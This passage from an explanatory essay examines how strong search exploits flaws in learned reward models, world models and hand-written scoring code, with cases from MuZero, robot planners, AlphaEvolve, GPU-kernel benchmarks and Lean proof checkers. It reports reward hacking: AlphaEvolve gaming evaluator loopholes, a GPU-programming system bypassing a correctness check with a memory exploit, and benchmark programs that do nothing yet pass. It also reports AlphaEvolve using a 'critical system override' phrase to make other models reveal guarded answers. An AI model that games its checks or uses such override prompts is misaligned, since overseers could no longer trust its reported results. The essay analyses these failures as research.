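where K is the KL divergence that selection is allowed to reach. Once K exceeds log M, further selection adds no achievable gain and risks over-optimisation. For best-of-N, K is close to log N − 1, so the useful number of candidates grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The gain grows much more slowly. If it were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

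Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction over that range, again with a large reward model in place of people and up to 8,192 candidates per question. The formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best true reward. But with the smallest reward models, a formula using log M without the square root fitted about equally well. The researchers also chose the best number of candidates by looking at the true reward, so the experiment doesn't show how well someone could set that number in advance.

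A softer limit is to select at random, favouring high scores, instead of always taking the highest. Yu, Li and Wang tried this in beam search. The share of selection steps that kept at least one sound beginning rose by about two percentage points on GSM8K and up to six on MATH. On level 4 problems, it rose by up to 12 points when the training data excluded that level. The change adds almost no computation, but these figures are for single steps, and the gain in solved problems could be smaller.

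They also tried completing each unfinished solution once and scoring the result. This raised the same measure by 1.7 to 6.0 percentage points when the search relied on the completed solutions alone. It takes far more computation, because the language model must write a whole solution for every candidate at every step.

Limiting optimisation can also lose part of its benefit. Gao and colleagues tested one limit in reinforcement learning, which retrains the language model to write answers that score highly. They penalised the model for moving away from its original behaviour. At any given distance from that behaviour, the true reward was no better than without the penalty, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that other training settings might give a different result.

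### Using several reward models or a better one

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the scores, for example by averaging them or taking the lowest. In the earlier example with one good option among 10,000 worthless ones, averaging four models with independent errors would raise the chance of choosing the good option from 21% to about 98%. Averaging would not remove errors that all four models share, such as overrating long answers.

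Aouad and colleagues list ensembles among the methods that can reduce over-optimisation, but Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles do not eliminate it. Running four models of the same size also takes four times as much compute as running one.

Better training addresses errors in the reward model itself. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trains a process reward model on both judgements of individual steps and final answers. The experiments kept four partial solutions at each step and varied the number of continuations of each. With 12 continuations, the larger version of the new model solved 4.9% more problems than an outcome value model on both MATH500 and Gaokao, a second set of mathematics problems. Its advantage was clearest at higher numbers of continuations. A process reward model trained on automatically generated labels did much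 worse, and its results varied more with the number of continuations.

### How this differs from chess and Go

A chess search can correct a wrong score by reaching positions that are obviously won, as Leela's did in Haque's endgame tests. In the mathematics experiments, the researchers knew the right answers but used them only to mark the program's choice. During the search, completed solutions, including wrong ones, were judged only by the reward model's scores, and generating more solutions did not make those scores more accurate.

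Self-play also corrects errors that are common in a chess or Go program's games, but a reward model usually stays fixed while the search selects ever more unusual answers. Developers can collect new human judgements of those answers and retrain the model. Gao and colleagues calculate that, in reinforcement learning, dividing the same total change d into k rounds with fresh feedback would add β·d·log k to the true reward. Their calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, and the extra rounds would not reduce the losses from ordinary noise.

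The other difference is that a program searching for an answer has no opponent. It makes every choice itself, so no opposing move blocks an answer that the reward model has overrated.

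## What does planning inside a learned model of the environment add?

A chess program can compute the exact position after each move, and a program that writes a solution line by line has the exact text after each addition. A robot pushing a block across a table has no exact rules for where the block will go. To plan, it needs a world model, a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The planner feeds each prediction back into the network to simulate a sequence of actions, then scores the outcome, often with a learned reward or value function. A bad choice can therefore come from a wrong prediction as well as a wrong score.

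### How a small prediction error grows

Suppose each prediction adds an error of 1 cm, and each step multiplies any existing error by g. If all the errors point the same way, the total after n steps is

1 + g + g² + … + g^(n−1) cm

The factor g depends on the physics. A ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl ends up in the same place from slightly different starts, so g is below 1. A pole balanced on its end falls further and further from upright, so g is above 1.

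| g | Error after 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.4 cm | 4.5 cm | 4.9 cm |
| 1 | 5 cm | 10 cm | 20 cm |
| 1.2 | 7.4 cm | 26 cm | 187 cm |

The network also receives its own imperfect predictions as inputs, which differ from the real observations in its training data. Training it on chains of its own predictions helps up to a point. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) measures how far away a target could be before the model stopped reliably ranking an expert's actions above random ones. With imagined plans of five steps, training on five-step chains instead of single steps extended that range from five steps to ten. Training on chains of up to twenty steps extended it no further. Another remedy is to predict all the future states at once from the planned actions. *Parallel Predictive World Models for Accurate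 and Efficient Long-Horizon Planning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this gave the lowest long-range error and the highest success of the prediction methods compared on four tasks.

The average error understates the problem, because a planner looks for the plan with the best predicted outcome. Suppose the best plan that the model predicts correctly ends 5 cm from the goal, but for one plan in 1,000 the model leaves out a wall and wrongly predicts that the plan reaches the goal exactly. A planner that tries 100 random plans has a 10% chance of including such a plan, and picks it if it does. With 1,000 plans the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is almost 100%. This is the optimizer's curse again, with the error in the predicted outcome instead of the score.

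### What MuZero's model predicts

MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, runs MCTS inside a learned model. It uses three functions:

- h turns the board or screen into a hidden state, a list of numbers: s⁰ = h(observations).
- g takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state: (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- f predicts the policy and the value from a hidden state: (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

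During training, the model is given the actions played in a stretch of a real game, and its predictions are compared with what happened over the next five steps. The predicted reward should match the reward received, the policy should match the visit shares from MCTS, and the value should match the result of the game. In Atari video games, the value target is instead the reward over the next few steps plus the search's estimate of what follows. The hidden state doesn't have to resemble the board.

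MuZero is given the legal moves in the current position, but not in the positions its learned model predicts. Its search also does not stop when a simulated game ends. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, it always uses the network's value, even where AlphaZero would use the exact result. Exact results therefore affect MuZero only through training.

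In Go, MuZero's search with a learned model matched AlphaZero's search with the real rules, even at ten seconds per move, about 100 times as long as the searches in training. In Atari, MuZero's average score stopped improving at around 100 simulations and fell slightly with more.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues trained an extra network to turn MuZero's hidden states back into pictures. In 9 × 9 Go and Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, the pictures stayed accurate for a few steps but were blurred after 20. In three Atari games they deteriorated faster, especially for small moving objects such as the ball in Pong. The predictions became much worse beyond five steps, the length used in training.

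### Actions that MuZero rarely takes

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared the total reward that MuZero's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total that the sequence actually earned. The comparison covered every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, a pole-balancing task, and every sequence of four in Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. Errors were larger for sequences that MuZero was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also inaccurate for the better behaviour that the same agent learned later, so searching with an early model would be a poor way to discover that behaviour.

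To test the model's predictions separately from the value network, the researchers scored positions by playing random actions inside the model. They searched with and without the policy network's guidance. Without guidance, search in the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but much less well than the same search with the true rules. With guidance, planning in the learned model improved on the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

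The policy network therefore both harms and helps the search. In KataGo's games, it kept the search away from the capture of a ring, which the search needed to examine. In MuZero, it also helps by keeping the search away from actions whose consequences the model predicts badly.

### More search, measured in real reward

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) gave trained MuZero agents more search than usual and recorded their actual reward. The usual amount was 10 to 50 simulations, depending on the task. At 625 simulations, the median reward across seven tasks was 4.7 percentage points lower than at the usual setting. When the researchers replaced the learned model with the real simulator, 625 simulations raised the median by about 2 points. The simulator's advantage may be slightly inflated, because it contains information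 the player cannot see, such as when the ghosts in Ms. Pacman will stop being edible.

The difference was clearer in Minipacman, a simplified Pac-Man, when the agents played in unfamiliar mazes. With the learned model, reward rose very slightly up to 125 simulations and then dropped sharply. With the simulator, it did not start to fall until 3,125 simulations. Using learned predictions therefore made the decline start much earlier, but reward still fell with the simulator's exact predictions because the search relied on a learned value function and policy.

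Another test by Hamrick and colleagues shows how large the value errors can be. They replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which examines every action instead of concentrating on those the policy prefers. Performance fell sharply, even with the real simulator. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, examining all five actions and taking the one with the highest value was much worse than following the policy network without search.

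The researchers also varied planning depth during training and measured the reward that the resulting policy network earned without search. Depth made little difference in most tasks. Deeper trees helped in Go, Sokoban, Ms. Pacman and Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum), but lowered the reward in Minipacman.

### When a longer search loses a good plan

Robot planners often use the cross-entropy method (CEM). *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) tested a version in which the planner samples 300 action sequences and keeps the 30 whose predicted outcomes are closest to the goal. It samples the next 300 around those, and repeats this 30 times. The final plan is the average of the sequences it keeps.

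Tian and colleagues ran the plan in a simulator after every round. In the Wall task, an agent must pass through a door into another room, and the planner uses DINO-WM, a published world model.

| Rounds of search | Plans that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| 11 | 56% |
| 30 | 39% |
| 60 | 28% |

The predicted distance to the goal kept falling while the plans got worse. Search amplified the error, since neither the model nor the scoring function changed. The planner had a working plan for 122 of the 148 problems at some point in the 30 rounds, but its final plan failed on 64 of those. Tripling the number of samples per round made no significant difference to the success rate.

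The researchers traced the fault to the training data. In the recorded images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions showed it moving only one. The model learned from both, and so underestimated how far actions would move the agent. The planner therefore chose plans with actions that were too large, and these plans worked only in the model. At round 10, about 85% of the difference in predicted distance between two plans also appeared in the simulator. At round 20 only 44% did, so most of the difference the planner was using to choose between plans was error.

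Further training with corrected positions raised success after 30 rounds from 39% to 82%. Tian and colleagues also found a fix that leaves the world model unchanged. A small extra network takes two consecutive predicted states and estimates the total action needed to get from one to the other. If the estimate differs from the planned action, the planner adds a penalty. This raised success to 76% and added 0.2% to the planning time.

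Wall was one of the worst cases. Of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved. The other six lost at most 8%, and the penalty brought them no significant gain. Replanning also helps, because the agent observes where it really is before making the next plan. With the standard replanning procedure on Wall, which stops each search after 10 rounds, CEM succeeded 88% of the time without the penalty and 89% with it.

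### Planning by gradient descent

A world model is a neural network, so a planner can calculate how a small change in each action would alter the predicted outcome. It can then improve the whole plan in small steps:

new actions = old actions − η × (gradient of the predicted distance to the goal)

where η sets the size of the step. This needs far fewer imagined plans than sampling does, but it also leads the planner directly to inputs that the model gets wrong.

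Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between the true and the predicted distance to the goal in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*. In PointMaze, where a ball rolls through a maze, gradient descent steadily reduced the predicted distance but not the true one. CEM had almost no gap, and the researchers suggested that sampling is more robust to model errors. Tian and colleagues' results agree for PointMaze, where CEM kept all 50 of the problems it had solved, but their Wall results show that this robustness does not extend to every task.

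*Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily following gradients can lead to states where a learned model's predictions are wrong. The planner in the paper adjusts the intermediate states of a plan as well as its actions. Starting from states far from the goal, Psenka and colleagues found tiny changes that made the model predict that the agent would reach the goal in one step without acting. Tiny changes to an image can cause similar errors in image classifiers.

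Their planner therefore ignores the gradients with respect to the states that enter the model. In Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, this raised success on 40-step plans from 46.6% to 59.0%. With 80-step plans, their planner's success fell to 10.4%, and CEM's fell from 61.4% to 2.8%. Psenka and colleagues measured success under the learned world model, so these falls presumably reflect how hard long plans are to find, not compounding error.

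Agrawal and colleagues changed the model instead. For each training example, they looked for the small change to the state and action that most increased the model's prediction error, then trained the model to predict the correct next state despite that change. For comparison, they also ran the planner's plans in the simulator and trained the model on what happened. The table gives the percentage of 50 trials that succeeded, with replanning. Reacher is a task for a two-jointed arm.

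| Task | Gradient descent, original model | Trained on the planner's own plans | Trained against misleading inputs | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | not tested | 76 | 66 |

Training against misleading inputs let gradient descent match or outperform CEM in about a tenth of the planning time. It also narrowed the gap between predicted and true distance. Training on the planner's own plans did not, although it supplied correct data about the plans that had gone wrong. Agrawal and colleagues think this is because the predicted distance still had many false low points where gradient descent could get stuck, whereas training against misleading inputs smoothed them out.

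### Replacing the learned parts

Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned predictions but kept the learned value. Alrasheed and colleagues replaced both learned parts in 16 simulated robot-arm tasks. They gave the planner the real simulator and a hand-coded score, the true distance of the hand and the objects from their target positions. The planner always looked five steps ahead. It succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away, but only 41% of the time when the target was 20 steps away. The fully learned version succeeded 40% of the time at 20 steps, so replacing both learned parts raised the success rate at that distance by about one percentage point.

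Most of the loss came from scoring a short plan by its distance to a faraway target. Progress can require a detour, such as moving the gripper into position before grasping, which may increase the distance at first. Good and bad plans can also end up about equally far from the target.

Planning further ahead helped, even though prediction errors compounded. For distant goals, planning five steps at a time with the learned model succeeded in 23% of trials without new observations, and in 30% with replanning from new observations. Extending the predictions as far as the goal raised success to 47%. Using nearby intermediate targets from an expert's demonstration raised it to 76%. A predictor 81 times larger was more accurate but did not extend the distance over which five-step plans were useful.

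*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) reports a similar result for another world model in a two-room task. The planner reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of those 100 steps away. Of three saved versions of the model, the one with the least accurate one-step predictions was the best at reaching distant goals. But in the Wall task, correcting the model's training data doubled success without changing the planner or how plans were scored, so the model's predictions were limiting performance there.

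## Do hand-written objectives hold up better under strong search?

The hand-coded score in the robot-arm tests had no training error, but it still misled the planner. A person who writes a score in code can know exactly what it computes, but the score may still differ from the goal, and a strong search is good at finding solutions that exploit the difference.

### A gap between the goal and the code

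Suppose the goal is a curve between x = 0 and x = 1 that never drops below zero and has the smallest possible area under it. The answer is the flat line at zero. A program can't check every point on a curve, so the scoring code checks 11 of them: 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. It rejects any curve that is negative at one of these points and calculates the exact area under the rest, counting any part below zero as negative. (The example is invented.)

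Now take the curve

f(x) = −c·sin²(10πx)

The curve is zero at all 11 points, so it passes the check, but it is negative everywhere between them. Its area is −c/2, so a larger c gives a better score without limit. Checking 101 points doesn't help, because −c·sin²(100πx) passes that check too. Scoring each curve several times and averaging doesn't help either, because the code makes the same error every time.

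A weaker search would never reveal the problem. If the program can try only straight lines, parabolas and cubics, the area under each one is exactly

(f(0) + 4f(½) + f(1)) / 6

The code checks all three heights, so no curve that passes can have a negative area, and the flat line scores best. The same code fails completely once the search can also try waves.

### Loopholes in AlphaEvolve's scoring code

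AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for programs in a similar way. A language model rewrites existing programs, an evaluator written by the user runs and scores each new version, and the best ones go back to the language model for further changes. Each program is usually a search method with a fixed time limit, such as 100 seconds, so one call to the language model can lead to millions of candidate solutions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports results on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several.

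They also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the set-up instead of solving the problem. One cause was code that used only a finite number of checks to test a condition on a whole function, such as never being negative.

The first problem tried with AlphaEvolve exposed a flaw in the evaluator. The task was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself, judged by the worst shift between 0 and 1. Mathematicians had proved that the best possible score lies between 0.37 and 0.411. The evaluator estimated the overlaps by numerical integration, which uses the function's values at a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a highly irregular function that exploited this method and got an impossibly high score.

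The proved limit made the error easy to notice. Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only step functions with fixed step sizes, whose overlaps a program can calculate exactly. That approach improved the bounds on several related problems.

Another evaluator was accurate but tested too narrow a range of inputs. A problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover an n × n grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. The researchers asked AlphaEvolve for a method that works for every n, but scored the method only on values of n that are perfect squares, such as 36 and 2,025. AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for all of those values, but its results for other values were inconsistent.

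An exact evaluator can close such gaps, but it is often slower. For one problem, the researchers wrote a fast evaluator that used rounded decimals and could accept wrong answers, and a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. A search could use the fast version and recheck its winner with the slow one. But if the search has spent its time on a loophole, the recheck will reject the winner without supplying a better one.

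Sometimes a theorem makes an approximate score safe. The goal of the kissing problem is to fit as many equal spheres as possible around a central one, with all of them touching it and none overlapping. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. Its evaluator added up the overlaps, but rounding errors usually keep this total from reaching exactly zero. The researchers accepted a total below about 10^−20 because they could then prove that an exact solution exists nearby.

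*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also uses AlphaEvolve, still relies on mathematicians to design scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics".

### GPU programs that did nothing

In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that combined a language model with evolutionary search to write programs for graphics chips (GPUs). The company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. A test harness ran and scored each program, and was supposed to check that the output was correct and measure the time taken.

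Some of the speed-ups were false. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* quotes the company's explanation that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let programs avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Sakana AI apologised, strengthened the harness and began revising its results.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* lists similar tricks that AI models have used on KernelBench, a set of GPU programming tasks. Some programs call existing library functions instead of using new code. Others contain new code but never run it. Some do nothing, and pass because the harness reads their output from memory that already holds the right answer. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) reports that cheating programs pass KernelBench's checks with fake speed-ups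 of 50 to 120 times.

A search for speed tends to lead to programs that do nothing. If a working program takes 1 millisecond and an empty one takes 0.01 milliseconds, the empty one appears 100 times faster, and no real improvement is likely to match that. Once an empty program passes the check, evolutionary search keeps it and produces variations on it.

Physical limits can expose the largest errors, much as the proved bound of 0.411 did for AlphaEvolve. A program that has to read 3 gigabytes from memory that supplies 3,000 gigabytes a second needs at least 1 millisecond, so a measured time of 0.01 milliseconds must be wrong. But this test could easily miss a loophole that made a program look 20% faster.

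### Misstated rewards and more capable agents

Earlier experiments had shown that a coded reward can work for a weak agent and fail for a stronger one. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents by reinforcement learning in four simulations. They wrote nine rewards that differed from the true goal in known ways, then varied the size of the agents' neural networks. The table shows how the true reward changed as the networks grew.

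| Simulation | How the coded reward differed from the goal | Did the true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | too small a penalty for acceleration | no | no |
| Traffic | too small a penalty for changing lanes | yes | yes |
| Traffic | average speed instead of commuting time | yes | yes |
| Traffic | speed measured only near a merge | yes | yes |
| Epidemic | too small a penalty for harm to health | no | no |
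| Epidemic | political cost left out | yes | yes |
| Riverraid (Atari game) | too little weight on smooth movement | no | no |
| Riverraid | penalty for shooting added | no | no |
| Blood sugar control | health risk counted, cost of treatment left out | yes | no |

The third row comes from a simulation in which cars join a highway from a ramp. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Large networks learned to stop on the ramp. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp, and each has 3 km to go. If the ramp car merges, everyone drives at 25 metres a second and arrives in 120 seconds. If it stops, the others drive at 30 and the average speed rises to 28.6, so the coded reward improves. But if the ramp car is still waiting an hour later, the average commute is at least 267 seconds. (These numbers are invented.)

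In most cases the coded reward and the true reward were strongly correlated, so a high correlation does not show that a reward is safe to optimise. The sudden falls are also hard to predict by testing weaker agents.

Four of the nine rewards did no harm as the networks grew. But with one of those four, the Riverraid reward with too little weight on smooth movement, the true reward rose and then fell as the agent trained for longer, much as it does when best-of-N sampling optimises a learned reward model. These agents became stronger through training rather than through longer search when choosing an action, but both apply more optimisation to a fixed score.

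### What a proof checker guarantees

The strongest case for hand-written scoring comes from proof checkers. Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which every step of a proof must follow from earlier results or from basic assumptions called axioms. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that a small trusted program called the kernel must check every proof. Like the rules of chess, the kernel's rules decide whether the search has succeeded.

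Suppose a search produces 10,000 attempted proofs, of which one is correct. A learned judge that accepts one in every 1,000 faulty proofs would accept about ten of them along with the correct one. A checker with no bugs would accept only the correct proof, however many faulty attempts the search added.

A proof checker does not estimate how promising an unfinished proof is, so something else has to guide the search. Mistakes in that guidance waste time but cannot make the checker accept a false theorem. The computer proof that Othello is a draw used its evaluation function in the same way.

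On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, an AI model made by his employer, Anthropic. The hypothesis, from 1859, states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code with a four-page note, without a conventional paper.

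Nobody could read 17 million lines in a day, but computers could check them. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after people had confirmed four things:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. Experts in Lean and number theory had already examined it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people built it and got the same proof file.
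3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, all accepted it.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate checks on all 175,187 files and found that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel, nanoda, found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems depend on.

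None of this requires anyone to understand the proof. Rubinstein began a guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems. Its second version is 265 pages long and still relies on 13 hypotheses that it does not prove. These gaps in the explanation do not affect the Lean proof.

### What people still have to check

A checker establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement means what people intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post from eight days before Alpöge's release, gives this attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem:

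for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake is fairly safe, because no search can prove a false statement. A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. If its author mistakenly wrote "if n ≥ 3 and n < 3", no number would meet the condition, so the statement would be true whatever followed. A search could then prove it in a line or two without proving anything about Fermat's problem.

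A proof can also be correct without establishing the larger claim it accompanies. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. According to Xena, about 38 of the 290 results with code do not state the paper's main theorem in Lean. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the main theorems.

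The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was unusually trustworthy because nobody had adjusted it to suit this proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year before the proof, as part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

Other statements are much harder to check. The AI company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, but the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. According to the Xena post, its author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, a set of exceptional cases. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a mistaken definition would probably have made it false.

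### When the checker has a bug

A proof checker is also a program, and a bug in it can let a false proof through. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you repeatedly halve even numbers, and triple odd ones and add 1, you always reach 1. The proof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug in how the kernel handled one kind of definition.

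According to the release note for the fix, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the bug could make the kernel accept any theorem. The nanoda checker did not have this bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the kernel bug and a separate bug in nanoda. Using two checkers therefore reduces the risk but does not remove it.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) described a fault outside Lean's kernel. Lean had two ways to evaluate an operation that cuts a piece out of a text, and they gave different answers in an extreme case. The security company used this contradiction to write a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof needed an extra axiom, which appears when a user asks Lean to list the axioms behind a theorem, so Rubinstein's check of the Riemann proof would have caught it.

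AI models had become good at finding bugs in Lean, though Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit one unless someone asked it to. He wanted a checker that was itself proven reliable, and his program con-leche has a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that set theory is consistent. It was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

### Repairing code and repairing networks

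Lean's developers could read the faulty code, see what was wrong and change it. According to a post-mortem quoted in Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they pushed a fix for the kernel one hour after the report. For the text-cutting fault, they merged a first fix in about three hours and a second five days after the report.

KataGo's errors with rings, by contrast, persisted through more than a year of extra training. A network has no single line of code to correct, so developers have to find examples of the error, train on them and test whether the improvement extends to other examples. But a correct change to a checker's rule applies to every proof that uses the rule, including proofs nobody has tried yet.

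This advantage begins only once someone knows there is a fault, and people often discover faults in code through behaviour too. Sakana AI published its speed-ups before it recognised the exploit. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* evaluates the agents' programs on real tasks that the agents could not see while improving them, a method that would work equally well for a learned score.

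A patch can also create new problems, as KataGo's hand-coded rule against passing did. Georgiev and colleagues had a similar problem with a game in which AlphaEvolve wrote programs to identify a hidden mathematical function. The programs could pay to question a cheap language model that knew the function but had been told not to reveal it. AlphaEvolve found questions that made the model reveal it anyway. The researchers then allowed only "yes" or "no" as answers and counted anything else as "yes". This worked better, but the model often answered harder questions incorrectly.

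The scoring code in that game was correct, and the weakness came from a learned model it relied on. The same was true of a logic puzzle in which cheap language models played guards who lied or told the truth. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that should have won $110 every time, but the strategy averaged only $83 because the guards misunderstood the questions. After several rewordings, AlphaEvolve told the guards that a "critical system override" required them to tell the truth, and won the full $110. Reading the scoring code would not have revealed this weakness.

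Readable code also helps less when people cannot state the goal exactly. Pan and colleagues knew the true reward in their traffic simulation, so they could have fixed the coded reward by replacing average speed with commuting time. A city using such a system would also have to decide how many minutes of commuting a given cut in emissions is worth, and it cannot learn that by inspecting the code.
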